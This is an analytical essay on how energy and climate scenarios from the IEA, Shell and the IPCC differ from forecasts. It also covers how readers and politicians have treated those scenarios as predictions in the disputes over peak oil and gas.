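# Does a missed outcome count against a scenario that was never meant to predict?

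## What is the difference between a scenario and a forecast?

A scenario describes one way the future might unfold, while a forecast states what somebody expects to happen. Governments, companies and scientific bodies use scenarios to plan for conditions that nobody can predict with confidence, such as energy use or greenhouse-gas emissions several decades from now.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, showed solar panels generating 740 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2035, up from 20 TWh in 2009, in its 2011 World Energy Outlook, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). Solar output had reached 2,723 TWh by 2025, more than three and a half times the 2035 figure and ten years early, as Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026) reports from the agency's latest outlook. The IEA answers such comparisons by saying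 that it was not forecasting. Its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) describes the outlook as a set of scenarios, "none of which is a forecast".

The headline in pv magazine had already called the 740 TWh a forecast, and it included a complaint from EuPD Research, a market-research firm, that the number was "too low". By the IEA's account, the number was not a forecast, so it could not be too low as one. The disagreement is partly about the word "forecast".

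### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with or without a stated probability. The IEA publishes forecasts, though not in its World Energy Outlook. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025) presents a "medium-term forecast" in which the world's renewable capacity more than doubles by 2030. If capacity has grown by only half by then, the forecast will have missed, even if the cause was a large country cancelling its subsidies, because forecasting capacity includes forecasting the subsidies that affect it.

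A projection, or more fully a *conditional projection*, is a statement of what would follow if certain assumptions held. *Annex I* (2022), from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a potential future course of some quantity, often the output of a model. It differs from a prediction because it depends on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports an example from the 2026 outlook, in which electricity use grows more than three times as fast as overall energy use between 2025 and 2035, provided that governments follow through on the policies they have announced.

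A scenario usually covers more than a projection. In the impacts volume of the IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007), a projection is a model's estimate for one element of a system, such as emissions or economic growth, whereas a scenario describes a possible future world and must be plausible and internally consistent. A scenario may combine several projections with a storyline, a written account of how the main forces develop and affect one another. The IPCC says that scenarios come without likelihoods, while forecasts show the outcomes considered most likely. Its usage varies, though. The IPCC's poster for policymakers, *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, lists projections, along with predictions and forecasts, as things that scenarios are not.

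The word "scenario" came from the film business. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), Leo Rosten took a slightly dated Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film and applied it to his colleagues' accounts of possible futures. Rosten was a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for the RAND Corporation, the American military research organisation. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, explained in 1979 that he and his colleagues chose the word "to deglamorize the concept", in a passage quoted in Pielke's *Hits and Misses* (2025). Kahn described a scenario as a more or less imaginative sequence of events, arranged to give each other context and form a coherent story. He said that some scenarios reflected the real world and some did not, and that nobody had to take one seriously merely because it was a scenario.

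Pielke dates the term to the 1960s. Parson, Burkett and colleagues (2006), in *Global-Change Scenarios*, a draft report for the United States government's climate research programme, trace it to RAND's crisis games, which began in the 1940s and 1950s. The earlier dating fits Kahn's "we" better, since he joined RAND in 1947 and founded his own think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. In the crisis games, a scenario was a sketch of a threatening situation that the players had to respond to. The quality of the sketch depended little on whether the situation later arose.

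Scenarios in climate and energy policy face stricter requirements than Kahn's did. The IPCC requires a scenario to be plausible, and Parson and colleagues go further. They rank statements about the future by how much confidence their makers claim, with predictions and forecasts at the top, then projections, then scenarios. But they set a minimum even for scenarios, because anyone who uses one for serious planning presumes that the situation, "or something like it", is likely enough to be worth the effort. A planner's scenario therefore commits its developers to a little more than Kahn's did. That commitment is breached if the scenario is shown to have been impossible, but not if it simply fails to occur.

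### Four types, and what a miss means for each

An *exploratory scenario* starts from present conditions and describes where they could lead. The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, prepared between 1997 and 1999, is a large example. According to Parson and colleagues, the work began with four storylines about the twenty-first century, which six modelling teams then turned into numbers. The IPCC published forty scenarios, but six "marker" scenarios got most of the attention: one for each storyline, plus two variants of a single storyline, one relying on fossil fuels and the other on low-carbon energy. The world could not follow both variants, so the developers knew at publication that at least one would not happen. A critic therefore cannot judge an exploratory scenario's quality just from the fact that it did not happen. The critic also has to find out whether the assumed conditions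 came about and whether the developers' reasoning from those conditions was sound.

A *baseline scenario* is the member of a set that assumes no major new policy. The term describes a scenario's role in the set, so a baseline can also be exploratory; the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) counts the Current Policies Scenario among its exploratory scenarios. In the 2026 edition, that scenario includes only policies that governments had implemented by August 2026. Under it, electricity supplies 28% of the world's final energy (the energy that reaches users) in 2035 and warming reaches about 2.9°C by 2100, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). The Stated Policies Scenario, which also includes policies that governments have announced, gives 29% and about 2.5°C. A baseline is meant for this kind of comparison, and it can be useful for that without coming true. If governments pass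 new laws and the baseline's outcome doesn't occur, the miss shows only that policy changed. A miss matters if policy stayed roughly as assumed and the numbers were still wrong, or if the developers presented the baseline, openly or by implication, as the future they expected.

Developers of a *normative scenario* start with a goal and look for a path that reaches it, which Parson and colleagues call "backcasting". One example is the IEA's Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, which in the 2026 outlook has electricity's share rising from 23% in 2025 to 35% in 2035. If the share is 30% in 2035, the world will have left the path, but that will not count against the claim that the path would have led to net zero. Someone could still challenge that claim, for instance by showing that no country could have built power grids as fast as the path required.

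Outcomes that exceed a normative scenario are harder to explain by governments' failure to act. Pielke points out that nuclear generation has trailed all of the IEA's normative scenarios since 2010, while additions of solar capacity have far exceeded them. Inaction might explain the nuclear shortfall but not the solar excess.

A *modal scenario* is the path that its authors think more likely than any other single path. The IPCC noted in the mitigation volume of *Climate Change 2007* that some studies use "scenario" for a best guess and aim to identify the most likely outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues offered *AI 2027* (2025), a narrative of AI development, as a best guess of this sort. A modal scenario is the type closest to a forecast, yet its authors should normally expect it not to happen. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of occurring once the earlier ones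 have occurred. The whole story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11%. No other path is as likely (a story that differs only at the last step has a chance of under 3%), but the odds are still about eight to one against. One miss is therefore weak evidence against the authors. A miss at the first step, or at several steps that they thought nearly certain, would be stronger evidence.

### P(y) and P(y | x)

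A forecast gives P(y), the probability of an outcome *y*, such as "electricity supplies at least 29% of final energy in 2035". A conditional projection gives P(y | x), the probability of *y* given the conditions *x* that a scenario assumes, such as "governments carry out the policies they have announced".

The IPCC's glossary, for example, defines a "1.5°C pathway" as a course of emissions that gives the world between a one-in-two and a two-in-three chance of holding warming below 1.5°C, or of returning to that level by around 2100. Here *x* is the course of emissions, *y* is the temperature result, and P(y | x) is between about 0.5 and 0.67. The definition does not cover whether the world will follow any such course.

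To get from the conditional projection to a forecast, one also needs the probability of the conditions, and a view of what happens without them:

P(y) = P(y | x) × P(x) + P(y | not x) × P(not x)

In an invented example, an analyst trusts the IEA's modelling and puts P(y | x) at 0.9, but she thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that governments will keep their word, and a 0.2 chance of reaching 29% if they do not. Her forecast is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41, so she fully accepts the conditional projection but would still bet against the outcome. The IEA does not supply P(x), because *x* is largely the conduct of the governments it advises. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the IEA's 2024 outlook, which says its purpose is to inform decision-makers and "not to predict how they will act".

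The formula also shows that *y* can come true even if *x* does not. Parson and colleagues make a related point about the IPCC's emissions scenarios, in which widely different combinations of social and economic factors produced similar emissions. An outcome that matches a scenario's number therefore does not prove that the scenario's developers understood the causes.

Using P(y | x) raises two practical difficulties. First, most developers publish a single value, such as 29%, with no range, so a critic must decide how far from 29% counts as wrong. Second, it is hard to say exactly what *x* was. According to pv magazine, the New Policies Scenario behind the 740 TWh of 2011 assumed that governments would put all their announced energy policies in place, in full and on time. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a scenario of the same name in the 2017 and 2018 editions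 as one in which current policies continue and governments renew them when they would otherwise expire. Because these conditions differ, a test of one is not a test of the other.

*x* also includes more than the policy assumptions that give the scenarios their names. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that all the scenarios in that edition start from the same latest data and make the same assumptions about population and economic growth. The IEA published them in November 2025, before the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz began at the end of February 2026. The agency has since called the crisis the largest energy supply shock in history. An error in the scenarios' figures for the oil trade might come from the crisis, whatever governments did about their policies.

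### Path, range and exercise

People who say "the scenarios were wrong" may be judging any of three things. The narrowest is a single path, which they judge by comparing one scenario's figure with the outcome, as the opening example does with 740 and 2,723 TWh.

The *range* of a set of scenarios is the span between its lowest and highest values for one quantity at one date. The three main scenarios of the 2026 outlook put electricity's share in 2035 at 28%, 29% and 35%, so their range is 28–35%. An outcome of 32% would match none of the three scenarios but fall inside the range. Without the normative scenario, the range shrinks to 28–29%, and the same outcome falls outside it. The IEA gives no probability that an outcome will fall within either range.

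Parson and colleagues regard the set of scenarios as "the appropriate unit of evaluation", because a careful set can deserve moderate confidence even though a single scenario usually does not. Some critics of the IEA also fault its whole range of scenarios. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios in the outlooks since 1993 vastly underestimated the growth of solar power. The New Policies figure alone could not support that criticism, because the outcome might have fallen within the range set by a higher scenario in the same edition.

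The *exercise* is what the developers and users did: choosing the uncertainties, building the set, arguing over it and using it to make decisions. Parson and colleagues recall a Cold War game about a Soviet invasion of Iran. One participant realised that the jet fuel available locally for an American response was ten times what planners had thought, because Iranian households cooked and heated with kerosene, an acceptable substitute. The finding was useful whether or not the Soviet Union ever invaded. An exercise can also go badly for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Parson and colleagues cite the Japanese war games before the Battle of Midway, in which biased scenarios made a course of action look more feasible than it was.

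## Why do the IEA, Shell and the IPCC say their scenarios do not predict?

The IEA, Shell and the IPCC all state that their scenarios are not predictions. Any forecaster could say the same of a bad forecast, so the statement alone is weak evidence that the scenarios were not meant to predict. It is stronger evidence if the organisations had good reasons not to predict, and if the rest of what they wrote is consistent with it.

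### The three disclaimers

The IEA has repeated its disclaimer for years. In *Understanding GEC Model scenarios*, an older guide to its Global Energy and Climate Model, the agency wrote that its scenarios "are not predictions". In a newer guide, it writes that no individual scenario in the World Energy Outlook "should be regarded as a forecast". It wants readers to compare possible futures and see "the levers and actions that produce them". The 2026 outlook appeared on 19 November, during the Hormuz crisis. According to Oil Review's *МЕА* (2026), a Ukrainian trade report, the IEA again stressed that the scenarios were not forecasts. It presented them as possible consequences of what governments decide about electrification, efficiency and imported fuel.

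The agency gave a fuller defence in 2024, after two senior Republicans in the United States Congress, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, complained about its modelling and said it was drifting away from energy security. Axios' *IEA defends energy outlooks in letter to GOP* (2024) describes the reply that Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, sent on 5 April. Birol wrote that none of the long-term scenarios should count as forecasts, and that achieving the policies in the Stated Policies Scenario "should not be taken for granted". He also defended the projection that, under those policies, world demand for fossil fuels would peak within the decade.

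Shell, the oil and gas company, has used scenarios since the early 1970s and now publishes three. In Archipelagos, countries put their own security first. In Surge, artificial intelligence speeds up economic growth. Horizon is normative and limits warming to 1.5°C. In a cautionary note to *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025), Shell states that its scenarios are "not intended to be projections or forecasts of the future" and that it designs them "to stretch management to consider even events that may only be remotely possible". It repeats the note almost word for word in *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026).

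Shell's denial is broader than the IEA's. The IEA rejects the word "forecast" but accepts "projection". Its press release for the 2025 outlook, *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025), describes the outlook as the most authoritative global source of energy analysis and projections. Shell rejects both words, which is hard to sustain because a number that follows from assumptions is a conditional projection. In the 2026 version of Shell's Archipelagos scenario, the world warms by 2.5°C by 2100, up from 2.2°C in the previous version, because Shell now assumes slower economic growth and less support for new low-carbon technologies.

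The IPCC took the strictest position. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) calls scenarios "images of the future" that are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The writing team agreed that there could be no "best guess" among its forty scenarios and declined to label any of them business as usual. It also chose an even number of storylines, because an odd number might have suggested a central case. It settled on four because it wanted more than two and thought that more than four would complicate the process. This choice is better evidence of intent than a disclaimer, because it affected what the team produced.

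### Shell's legal reasons

Unlike the IEA and the IPCC, Shell has shareholders, which gives it another reason for its disclaimer. A shareholder who loses money might sue over an optimistic statement about the future. The United States Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 can protect a company against such suits if the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Shell cites the Act in its 2026 note and tells investors not to rely on the scenarios when making decisions about its securities. It also lists words that mark a forward-looking statement, such as "could", "probably" and "will".

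The legal text fits awkwardly with the disclaimer above it, where Shell tells readers that the scenarios do not predict likely events. In the legal text, Shell defines forward-looking statements as statements of future expectations and warns that anything other than a statement of historical fact may count as one. A cautious company would want both protections even if its analysts privately thought Archipelagos the most likely future. The note is therefore weak evidence of what the analysts thought, and it has no bearing on whether their reasoning was good.

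Shell does make forecasts, but in documents other than its scenarios. It prepares an operating plan for the next three years and an outlook for the next ten, updates both every year, and says that they reflect what it "can reasonably expect to see". So the company does not consider the future of energy impossible to forecast. Its target of net-zero emissions by 2050 lies outside the period these forecasts cover.

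### Governments decide the outcome

The IEA mainly argues that the future of energy depends on what governments choose, and that predicting their choices is not its job. An energy minister deciding whether to subsidise electric cars needs to know how much oil her country will import with the subsidy and how much without it. A forecast that averages the two cases, weighted by the chance that she will approve the subsidy, doesn't help her, and the chance itself doesn't either, since she is the one deciding. An agency that writes for ministers does better to publish conditional projections and leave the decision to them.

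For example, in the Stated Policies Scenario of the IEA's 2026 outlook, the world uses just over 101 million barrels of oil a day in 2035. The IEA added an Additional Response Case, in which governments respond to the Hormuz crisis with faster electrification, more efficiency and a switch to other fuels. Oil use in that case is 4.4 million barrels a day lower, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). A minister can use that difference without knowing how likely governments are to respond this way.

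Energy analysts also have no special skill in predicting elections, and a better model of power markets would not help them do it. The IEA's 2025 outlook showed 30% less renewable capacity in the United States in 2035 than its 2024 outlook had, because policy changed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

The IEA's governance also makes such predictions awkward. Representatives of its member countries' energy ministries sit on its governing board, according to *Restoring the International Energy Agency’s Energy Security Mission* (2024), a report by Senator Barrasso's staff on the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. If the IEA published the probability that each government would keep its promises, it would be publicly judging the governments represented on its board.

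The IEA still has to make some judgements about what governments will do. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, explains that the Stated Policies Scenario includes policies that are "firmly developed" even if they are not yet in force, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them. Deciding which policies are firm partly depends on such judgements. Staff of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources call them guesses, though "educated ones".

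Birol's letter gives this criticism some support. The IEA had dropped its Current Policies Scenario in 2020, and the Republicans wanted it back. Birol replied that it "was not a policy-neutral approach", because it left out policies that governments had announced. But a scenario meant to show what would follow from today's laws has to leave out policies that are not yet law. Omitting them is a fault only if a scenario ought to resemble what will probably happen, so Birol was defending the choice of scenario by a standard that belongs to forecasts.

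Barrasso relied on the same standard. He told Axios that "pie-in-the-sky promises of politicians" were no substitute for enacted laws, and he asked the agency for "sober analyses of the real world". His staff had a better argument, which does not depend on prediction. Nobody can measure what a policy costs or achieves against a baseline that already includes it. Carbon Brief's *IEA* reports that the IEA restored the Current Policies Scenario in 2025, after pressure from the Trump administration.

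The argument from policy choice is also weaker for readers who are not ministers. A company deciding whether to build a gas terminal has no control over climate policy in the countries that might buy the gas, so it has to put some probability on that policy, even if only implicitly. The IEA can reasonably leave that task to others, but the task is possible, and the agency does it itself in its renewables forecasts, which look about five years ahead.

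Finally, governments do not control everything that affects the outcome. Subsidies affect the price of a solar panel, but so do factory design, competition and the cost of materials. The IEA's scenarios also differ in their assumptions about technology as well as policy. The IEA says its 2025 Current Policies Scenario takes a cautious view of how fast new technologies spread, while its Stated Policies Scenario assumes lower barriers to them. In the Current Policies Scenario, the power sector adds about 540 gigawatts of solar capacity a year until 2035, roughly the present rate, although manufacturers in 2024 could have made more than twice as many solar modules as the world installed.

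If solar additions double by 2030 without any government passing a new energy law, the IEA could not blame policy for the miss. The agency says the scenario shows what happens if power grids struggle to absorb solar and wind and deployment stagnates, so a defender might call the stagnation an assumption. The solar figure would then be true by definition, and readers would learn nothing about solar from it.

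### Nobody understands the system well enough

The IPCC's argument would hold even if every government announced its policies for the next century and kept to them. The IPCC team says that scientists can sometimes predict the future states of systems they understand well, but that they understand emissions over a century poorly. Emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology, which affect one another in ways that nobody can model with confidence. The team concluded that "to predict emissions accurately is virtually impossible".

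Its list of uncertainties explains why more research would not solve the problem. Analysts may have poor data or the wrong model, or they may have left something out because they did not know about it. The team calls this last kind completeness uncertainty, a term from the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, and nobody can measure it, even in principle. A probability distribution for emissions in 2100 would therefore leave out an unknown amount of uncertainty, and readers might think it more complete than it was.

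There is also a practical reason not to predict, which is that planners given a single best guess may prepare only for that future. Four different futures, with none marked as likelier, give them a reason to look for policies that work tolerably well in all four. The IPCC team hoped for this, writing that people who use scenarios intelligently can design policies "in a more robust way".

Not knowing the future is a reason to publish a wide range of scenarios, but several of the IPCC team's choices narrowed the range. The team decided not to consider "surprises" and wrote no "disaster" scenarios. All four storylines describe worlds that are generally richer than the present one. In many of the runs, the modelling groups also kept population and economic output within agreed limits, which the team acknowledges reduced the differences between scenarios. There can be good reasons for such choices,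 since shared inputs make models easier to compare. But believing that the next century is unpredictable does not justify them, and gives no grounds for leaving out a century of economic decline.

The team wrote that the scenarios covered a wide range "but not all possible futures", and warned that rare events could lead to outcomes fundamentally different from those in its models. It therefore did not hide the gaps, but admitting them does not explain why a reader planning for an uncertain century should want a set without disasters. The team claimed that the set still spanned enough of the uncertainty, which can be checked by comparing the set with the outcomes.

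The argument from ignorance also weakens the conditional projections that developers want to keep. The IPCC team lists the relationship between average income and diet as a source of uncertainty, and diet affects greenhouse gas emissions from farming. Modellers use relationships like this one to turn a scenario's assumptions into its numbers. If nobody understands them well enough to estimate P(y), then estimates of P(y | x) are also shaky, though perhaps less so because the analyst does not have to guess the conditions as well. Developers who appeal to ignorance should still give a margin of error with their conditional figures, but most do not.

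How much our ignorance of the future excuses a missed outcome also depends on how far off the date is. The IPCC team was writing about 2100. It would be odd to use its argument to excuse a missed projection of oil demand for 2030, when Shell and the IEA both publish forecasts that far ahead.

### Publication can change the outcome

A scenario may also fail to come true because people read it and act on it. Suppose an agency shows that current policies lead to 2.9°C of warming. Alarmed governments pass new laws, and warming stops at 2°C. The analysts did what the public needed from them. If the miss counted against them, they would have scored better had everyone ignored their work. On this view, developers should not predict the behaviour of people who will read the prediction, because it will influence what they do.

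Scenario developers do want to influence their readers. Birol has urged decision-makers to use the IEA's analysis to understand "how to accelerate this clean energy transformation". Staff of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources quote the passage as evidence of advocacy.

Such influence does not make a correct public forecast impossible in principle. In an invented example, warming would reach 2.9°C if nobody published a forecast, and each degree by which the published figure exceeds 2°C frightens governments into cuts worth half a degree. If the forecaster publishes the figure *f*, the outcome is

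2.9 − 0.5 × (*f* − 2)

A published forecast of 2.9 leads to an outcome of 2.45 and so misses, while a forecast of 2.6 leads to an outcome of 2.6 and is correct even though everyone has read it. To find that number, the forecaster needs to know how strongly governments react, and nobody knows that for climate policy. A projection that includes "no new policies" among its conditions avoids the problem, because any new laws it prompts mean that the condition has not been met.

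A developer who excuses a miss by saying that the scenario defeated itself needs evidence that somebody acted because of the scenario, and that the action was large enough to account for the gap. This excuse would be hard to make for the IEA's 2011 solar figure, which already assumed that governments would carry out their announced policies. Its defenders would have to show that the world built several times as much solar power because the IEA had projected so little.

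In one case, officials cited an IEA scenario to justify a decision that would probably have helped the scenario come true. In early 2024 the Biden administration paused approvals for new exports of liquefied natural gas. At a Senate hearing that February, David Turk, the deputy energy secretary and a former deputy head of the IEA, justified the pause with projections from the agency's 2023 outlook, according to staff of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Those projections had world gas demand peaking before 2030. If the pause had led to fewer export terminals, less gas would have reached foreign buyers, which would have tended to hold demand down.

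Even here, the scenario probably did not cause the decision. The staff write that the administration "exploited" the projections, which suggests that officials already wanted the pause and found the numbers convenient. Any lasting effect on gas demand is also hard to see. By its 2025 outlook, the IEA projected that gas demand would rise into the 2030s under stated policies, mainly because of changes in American policy and lower prices. It also reported that companies had approved a surge of new export projects that year.

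Barrasso's staff worry about self-fulfilment on a larger scale. They think the IEA's projected peaks discourage investment in oil and gas, which could lead to shortages. If scenarios are influential enough to make themselves false, they may also make themselves true. A developer that excuses its misses as self-defeating should therefore also discount some of its successes.

### Predictions beside the disclaimers

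Shell and the IEA do not always follow their own disclaimers. In the key messages of its 2025 scenarios, Shell said oil demand "is likely to grow" by 3 to 5 million barrels a day into the early 2030s. It also called a peak in carbon dioxide emissions from energy "likely within a decade" and net-zero emissions "likely, but timing is uncertain". Shell attached no conditions to these statements of probability, so they are forecasts, and they appear on the same page as the cautionary note.

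Shell's scenarios seem to give it little basis for calling net zero "likely". In Horizon, Shell assumes that the world pursues the 1.5°C goal, so reaching net zero in that scenario is not evidence that the world will reach it. Shell gives no probability for either of its two exploratory scenarios. It also writes that "only governments can create the framework" for meeting the Paris Agreement's goal, so calling net zero likely means predicting, at least partly, how governments will behave.

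The three statements also differ in how testable they are. By 2035 it should be clear whether emissions have peaked, and the oil figure will be testable a little earlier. The net-zero statement has no date, so it can never be shown false. In the 2026 edition, Shell kept the statements about peak emissions and net zero. On oil, it dropped the number and the word "likely", and wrote that demand "grows modestly but is in decline after 2040".

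The IEA's departures are less obvious. In the 2024 outlook, the IEA wrote that "an easing in underlying market balances and prices is on the horizon" for oil and gas. It based this on the Stated Policies Scenario, in which spare capacity to produce crude oil rises to 8 million barrels a day by 2030. The conclusion is worded as a forecast, although it depends on the scenario's assumptions. In the same passage, the IEA said the potential for near-term disruption was high and pointed to the Strait of Hormuz. It was right about that risk, and the crisis began less than two years later.

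Birol went further when he presented the 2026 outlook. Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock* reports that he said the outlook explored "the range of energy futures", but also that he saw no "credible pathway" for the energy world to return to its state before the Iran war. By ruling out that return, he made a prediction, even if he did not choose among the remaining futures.

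In the 2025 outlook, the IEA asks what its scenarios allow it "to assert with confidence about the future" and answers by listing what they have in common. This does not strictly contradict the disclaimer in its guide, which concerns individual scenarios. But a finding shared by every scenario is a safe guide to the future only if the scenarios differ in the respects that matter. One finding the IEA lists is that the world's need for energy services grows as populations and incomes rise. The scenarios share their assumptions about population and income, which largely explains why they agree.

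The same list includes a more specific claim, that global nuclear capacity "is set to increase by at least one-third to 2035". It has a quantity and a date but no policy condition, so if capacity has grown by only a fifth by then, the IEA's forecast will have been wrong.

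## Do readers use scenarios as forecasts anyway?

Many readers treat scenarios as forecasts, including some who first quote the disclaimer that they are not. Most of the evidence comes from two cases, the IEA's World Energy Outlook and RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway that many climate researchers called "business as usual". It is easy to show that readers in both cases wrote about a scenario as if it were a forecast, but much harder to find a decision that somebody would have made differently without that mistake.

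### The fight over peak oil

From 2023, the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario showed world demand for coal, oil and gas each peaking before 2030. The result depended on governments carrying out the policies they had announced, but readers often left out that condition.

Readers can treat a scenario as a forecast even when they have read the disclaimer. Mills and Atkinson (2025) quote it in *Energy Delusions*, a critique of the outlook's 2024 edition that they wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank. They also give dictionary definitions of "forecast" and "scenario". They then report that the media and analysts treat the outlook as a forecast, and call it "fanciful to forecast" that growth in fossil fuel use will end within about six years. Atkinson once ran the IEA's oil division, and Reuters reported that he hoped to influence the new Trump administration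 (Volcovici, 2025).

In June 2025 that administration's energy secretary, Chris Wright, took up the complaint. He called the peak "nonsensical" and pointed out that consumption had risen for decades, according to Axios' *DOE secretary joins criticism of energy agency's oil forecast* (2025). Axios used "forecast" in the headline and "projection" in the text. A month later Wright said that the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw from it, as Rigzone's *USA Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green Leaning Energy Forecasts* reports. Decades of rising consumption are a good reason to doubt a forecast of a peak, but a weaker objection to the claim that demand would peak *if* governments did what they had announced, because governments had not done those things in the past.

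Some readers also lost track of which scenario the number came from. The Institute for Energy Research, an American think tank that favours fossil fuels, attributes the peak before 2030 to the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which every government meets every climate pledge. But the Stated Policies Scenario, which leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them, also showed the peak. Someone who thinks of the number as "the IEA forecast" has little reason to look up its assumptions.

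### One edition, two "forecasts"

In the Current Policies Scenario, which the IEA restored in November 2025, oil demand rises from about 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050. In the Stated Policies Scenario, it peaks at about 102 million around 2030 and falls to 96.9 million by 2050. Rigzone's *IEA Backs Bullish Oil Demand Growth Scenario in Tone Shift* notes that the IEA did not call either path more likely, and Birol told its reporter that much would depend on government policies for electric transport.

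Some readers decided for themselves which scenario was the main one. S&P Global's *IEA sees global oil demand rising until 2050 under current policies* (2025) called the Current Policies Scenario the "base scenario", and a Reuters columnist in BOE Report wrote that it appeared to be one. The Institute for Energy Research said that the IEA was "no longer forecasting peak oil". Scientific American reported that gas prices, security worries and weak climate policy would delay the end of fossil fuel growth until at least 2050.

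Climate campaigners reading the same edition focused on the other scenario, Stated Policies. Oil Change International's *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025) called it "business-as-usual" and said oil and coal were "on track to peak by 2030". The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* called it the IEA's "central case". In Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?*, Laurence Tubiana, an architect of the Paris Agreement, called it the "main scenario".

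The two sides disagreed about the future of oil, but each judged the scenario it disliked by whether it was realistic and cited the one it liked as the path the world was on. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists told reporters that the Current Policies Scenario was "not representative of reality" and that it was irrational to imagine a world with 2.9°C of warming. That is an odd criticism of an exploratory scenario, since one reason to imagine a bad future is to avoid it. *International Energy Agency reanimates fossil fuels growth scenario* (2025), by the shareholder campaign group Follow This, treated the scenario as a warning and called it "a wake-up call, not a forecast".

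The Reuters columnist made a better objection when he doubted that buyers would keep refusing electric cars as they became cheaper. In the Current Policies Scenario, electric cars stay at around 15% of sales in countries such as the United States and India. His objection is about what would follow from current policies, which is what the IEA claimed to show.

In 2018 the sides in this dispute were reversed. The IEA's central scenario was then the New Policies Scenario, in which fossil fuel demand kept growing. In a Common Dreams (2018) article, Oil Change International complained that decision-makers used it as their "default guide", and that governments and investors had cited it in support of Australian coal mines and Arctic oil drilling. The group wanted the IEA to make a goals-based scenario the central one. In 2021, according to the Senate staff report, 150 environmental groups asked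 the IEA to make its net-zero scenario central. Republicans in Congress later wanted the Current Policies Scenario back as the baseline. The environmental groups and the Republicans both assumed that readers would treat the central scenario as the expected future.

The 2026 edition came out during the Hormuz crisis, and some of the coverage again left out the conditions. The Associated Press story in Boston 25 News has the subheading "Flagship report forecasts energy future" and says the IEA "forecasts" that oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz could fall from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030. The story does use the word "could" and explains that the outlook contains several scenarios, but it doesn't tell readers that the 8.5 million applies to only one version of events. Oil Review reported the same figures with their condition, that threats to shipping last a long time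 and importers respond with new pipelines, other suppliers and lower demand. The IEA also examined what would happen if the conflict were settled.

### Did companies invest too little?

The most serious charge against the IEA is that its projected peak in demand led companies to spend too little on oil and gas. RealClearWire's *Expert Study Shows Sanity Returning to Global Oil Forecasts* (2026) states that banks and companies used the old Current Policies Scenario to estimate how many billions they needed to invest. If so, removing it in 2020 could have made their estimates too low. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, Atkinson and Sieminski's critique of the 2025 edition for the National Center for Energy Analytics, claims more cautiously that projections of a near-term peak "can influence investment decisions".

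Atkinson and Sieminski estimate that if companies keep spending on exploration at the present level, the shortfall over ten years would be $300 billion under the Stated Policies Scenario and $750 billion under the Current Policies Scenario. Both figures are conditional projections. The larger one is a shortfall only if demand follows current policies, so anyone who cites it as proof of underinvestment is using that scenario as a forecast.

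Even if spending is too low, the IEA may not be the cause. Atkinson and Sieminski write that spending on oil and gas exploration and development fell by 30% about a decade ago and has stayed near the lower level since. The IEA was still publishing the Current Policies Scenario then. According to the Senate staff, the last two versions, from 2018 and 2019, had oil demand reaching 110.5 to 111.5 million barrels a day in 2030. Companies therefore had a scenario of strong growth for several years and still did not return to their earlier spending. The IEA's later projection of a peak in oil demand cannot explain the fall, though it might have helped prevent a recovery.

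Companies also had forecasts that were more optimistic about oil demand. Wood Mackenzie, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan all expected demand to grow until at least 2030, and ExxonMobil's August 2024 outlook projected that it would stay near 100 million barrels a day until 2050. Mills and Atkinson point out that BP abandoned its plan to cut oil and gas output by 25% by 2030, and that Shell weakened its climate targets. They offer these cases as evidence that the IEA was too optimistic about the energy transition. The cases also suggest that the IEA's projected peak did not determine the two companies' strategies.

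The same goes for gas. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, demand peaked by 2030 under stated policies, yet companies approved a surge of new export projects in 2025. By 2030 the new plants should raise the world's capacity to export liquefied natural gas by about 300 billion cubic metres a year, or 50%.

Two chairmen on the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) wrote to Birol that the IEA's scenarios could "misguide capital investment". They said that dropping the Current Policies Scenario had undermined investment in developing countries, but their source was a post on X by NJ Ayuk, who heads the African Energy Chamber, an industry group. Their other example was the Biden administration's pause on gas export approvals. Officials cited the IEA's projection even though they had another from their own Energy Information Administration, which showed gas demand growing until 2050. If they chose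 the IEA's projection because it was more convenient, it did not mislead them. Senator Barrasso's staff partly agreed, writing that the IEA "is not to blame" for the administration's judgement, although they thought it had contributed to the result.

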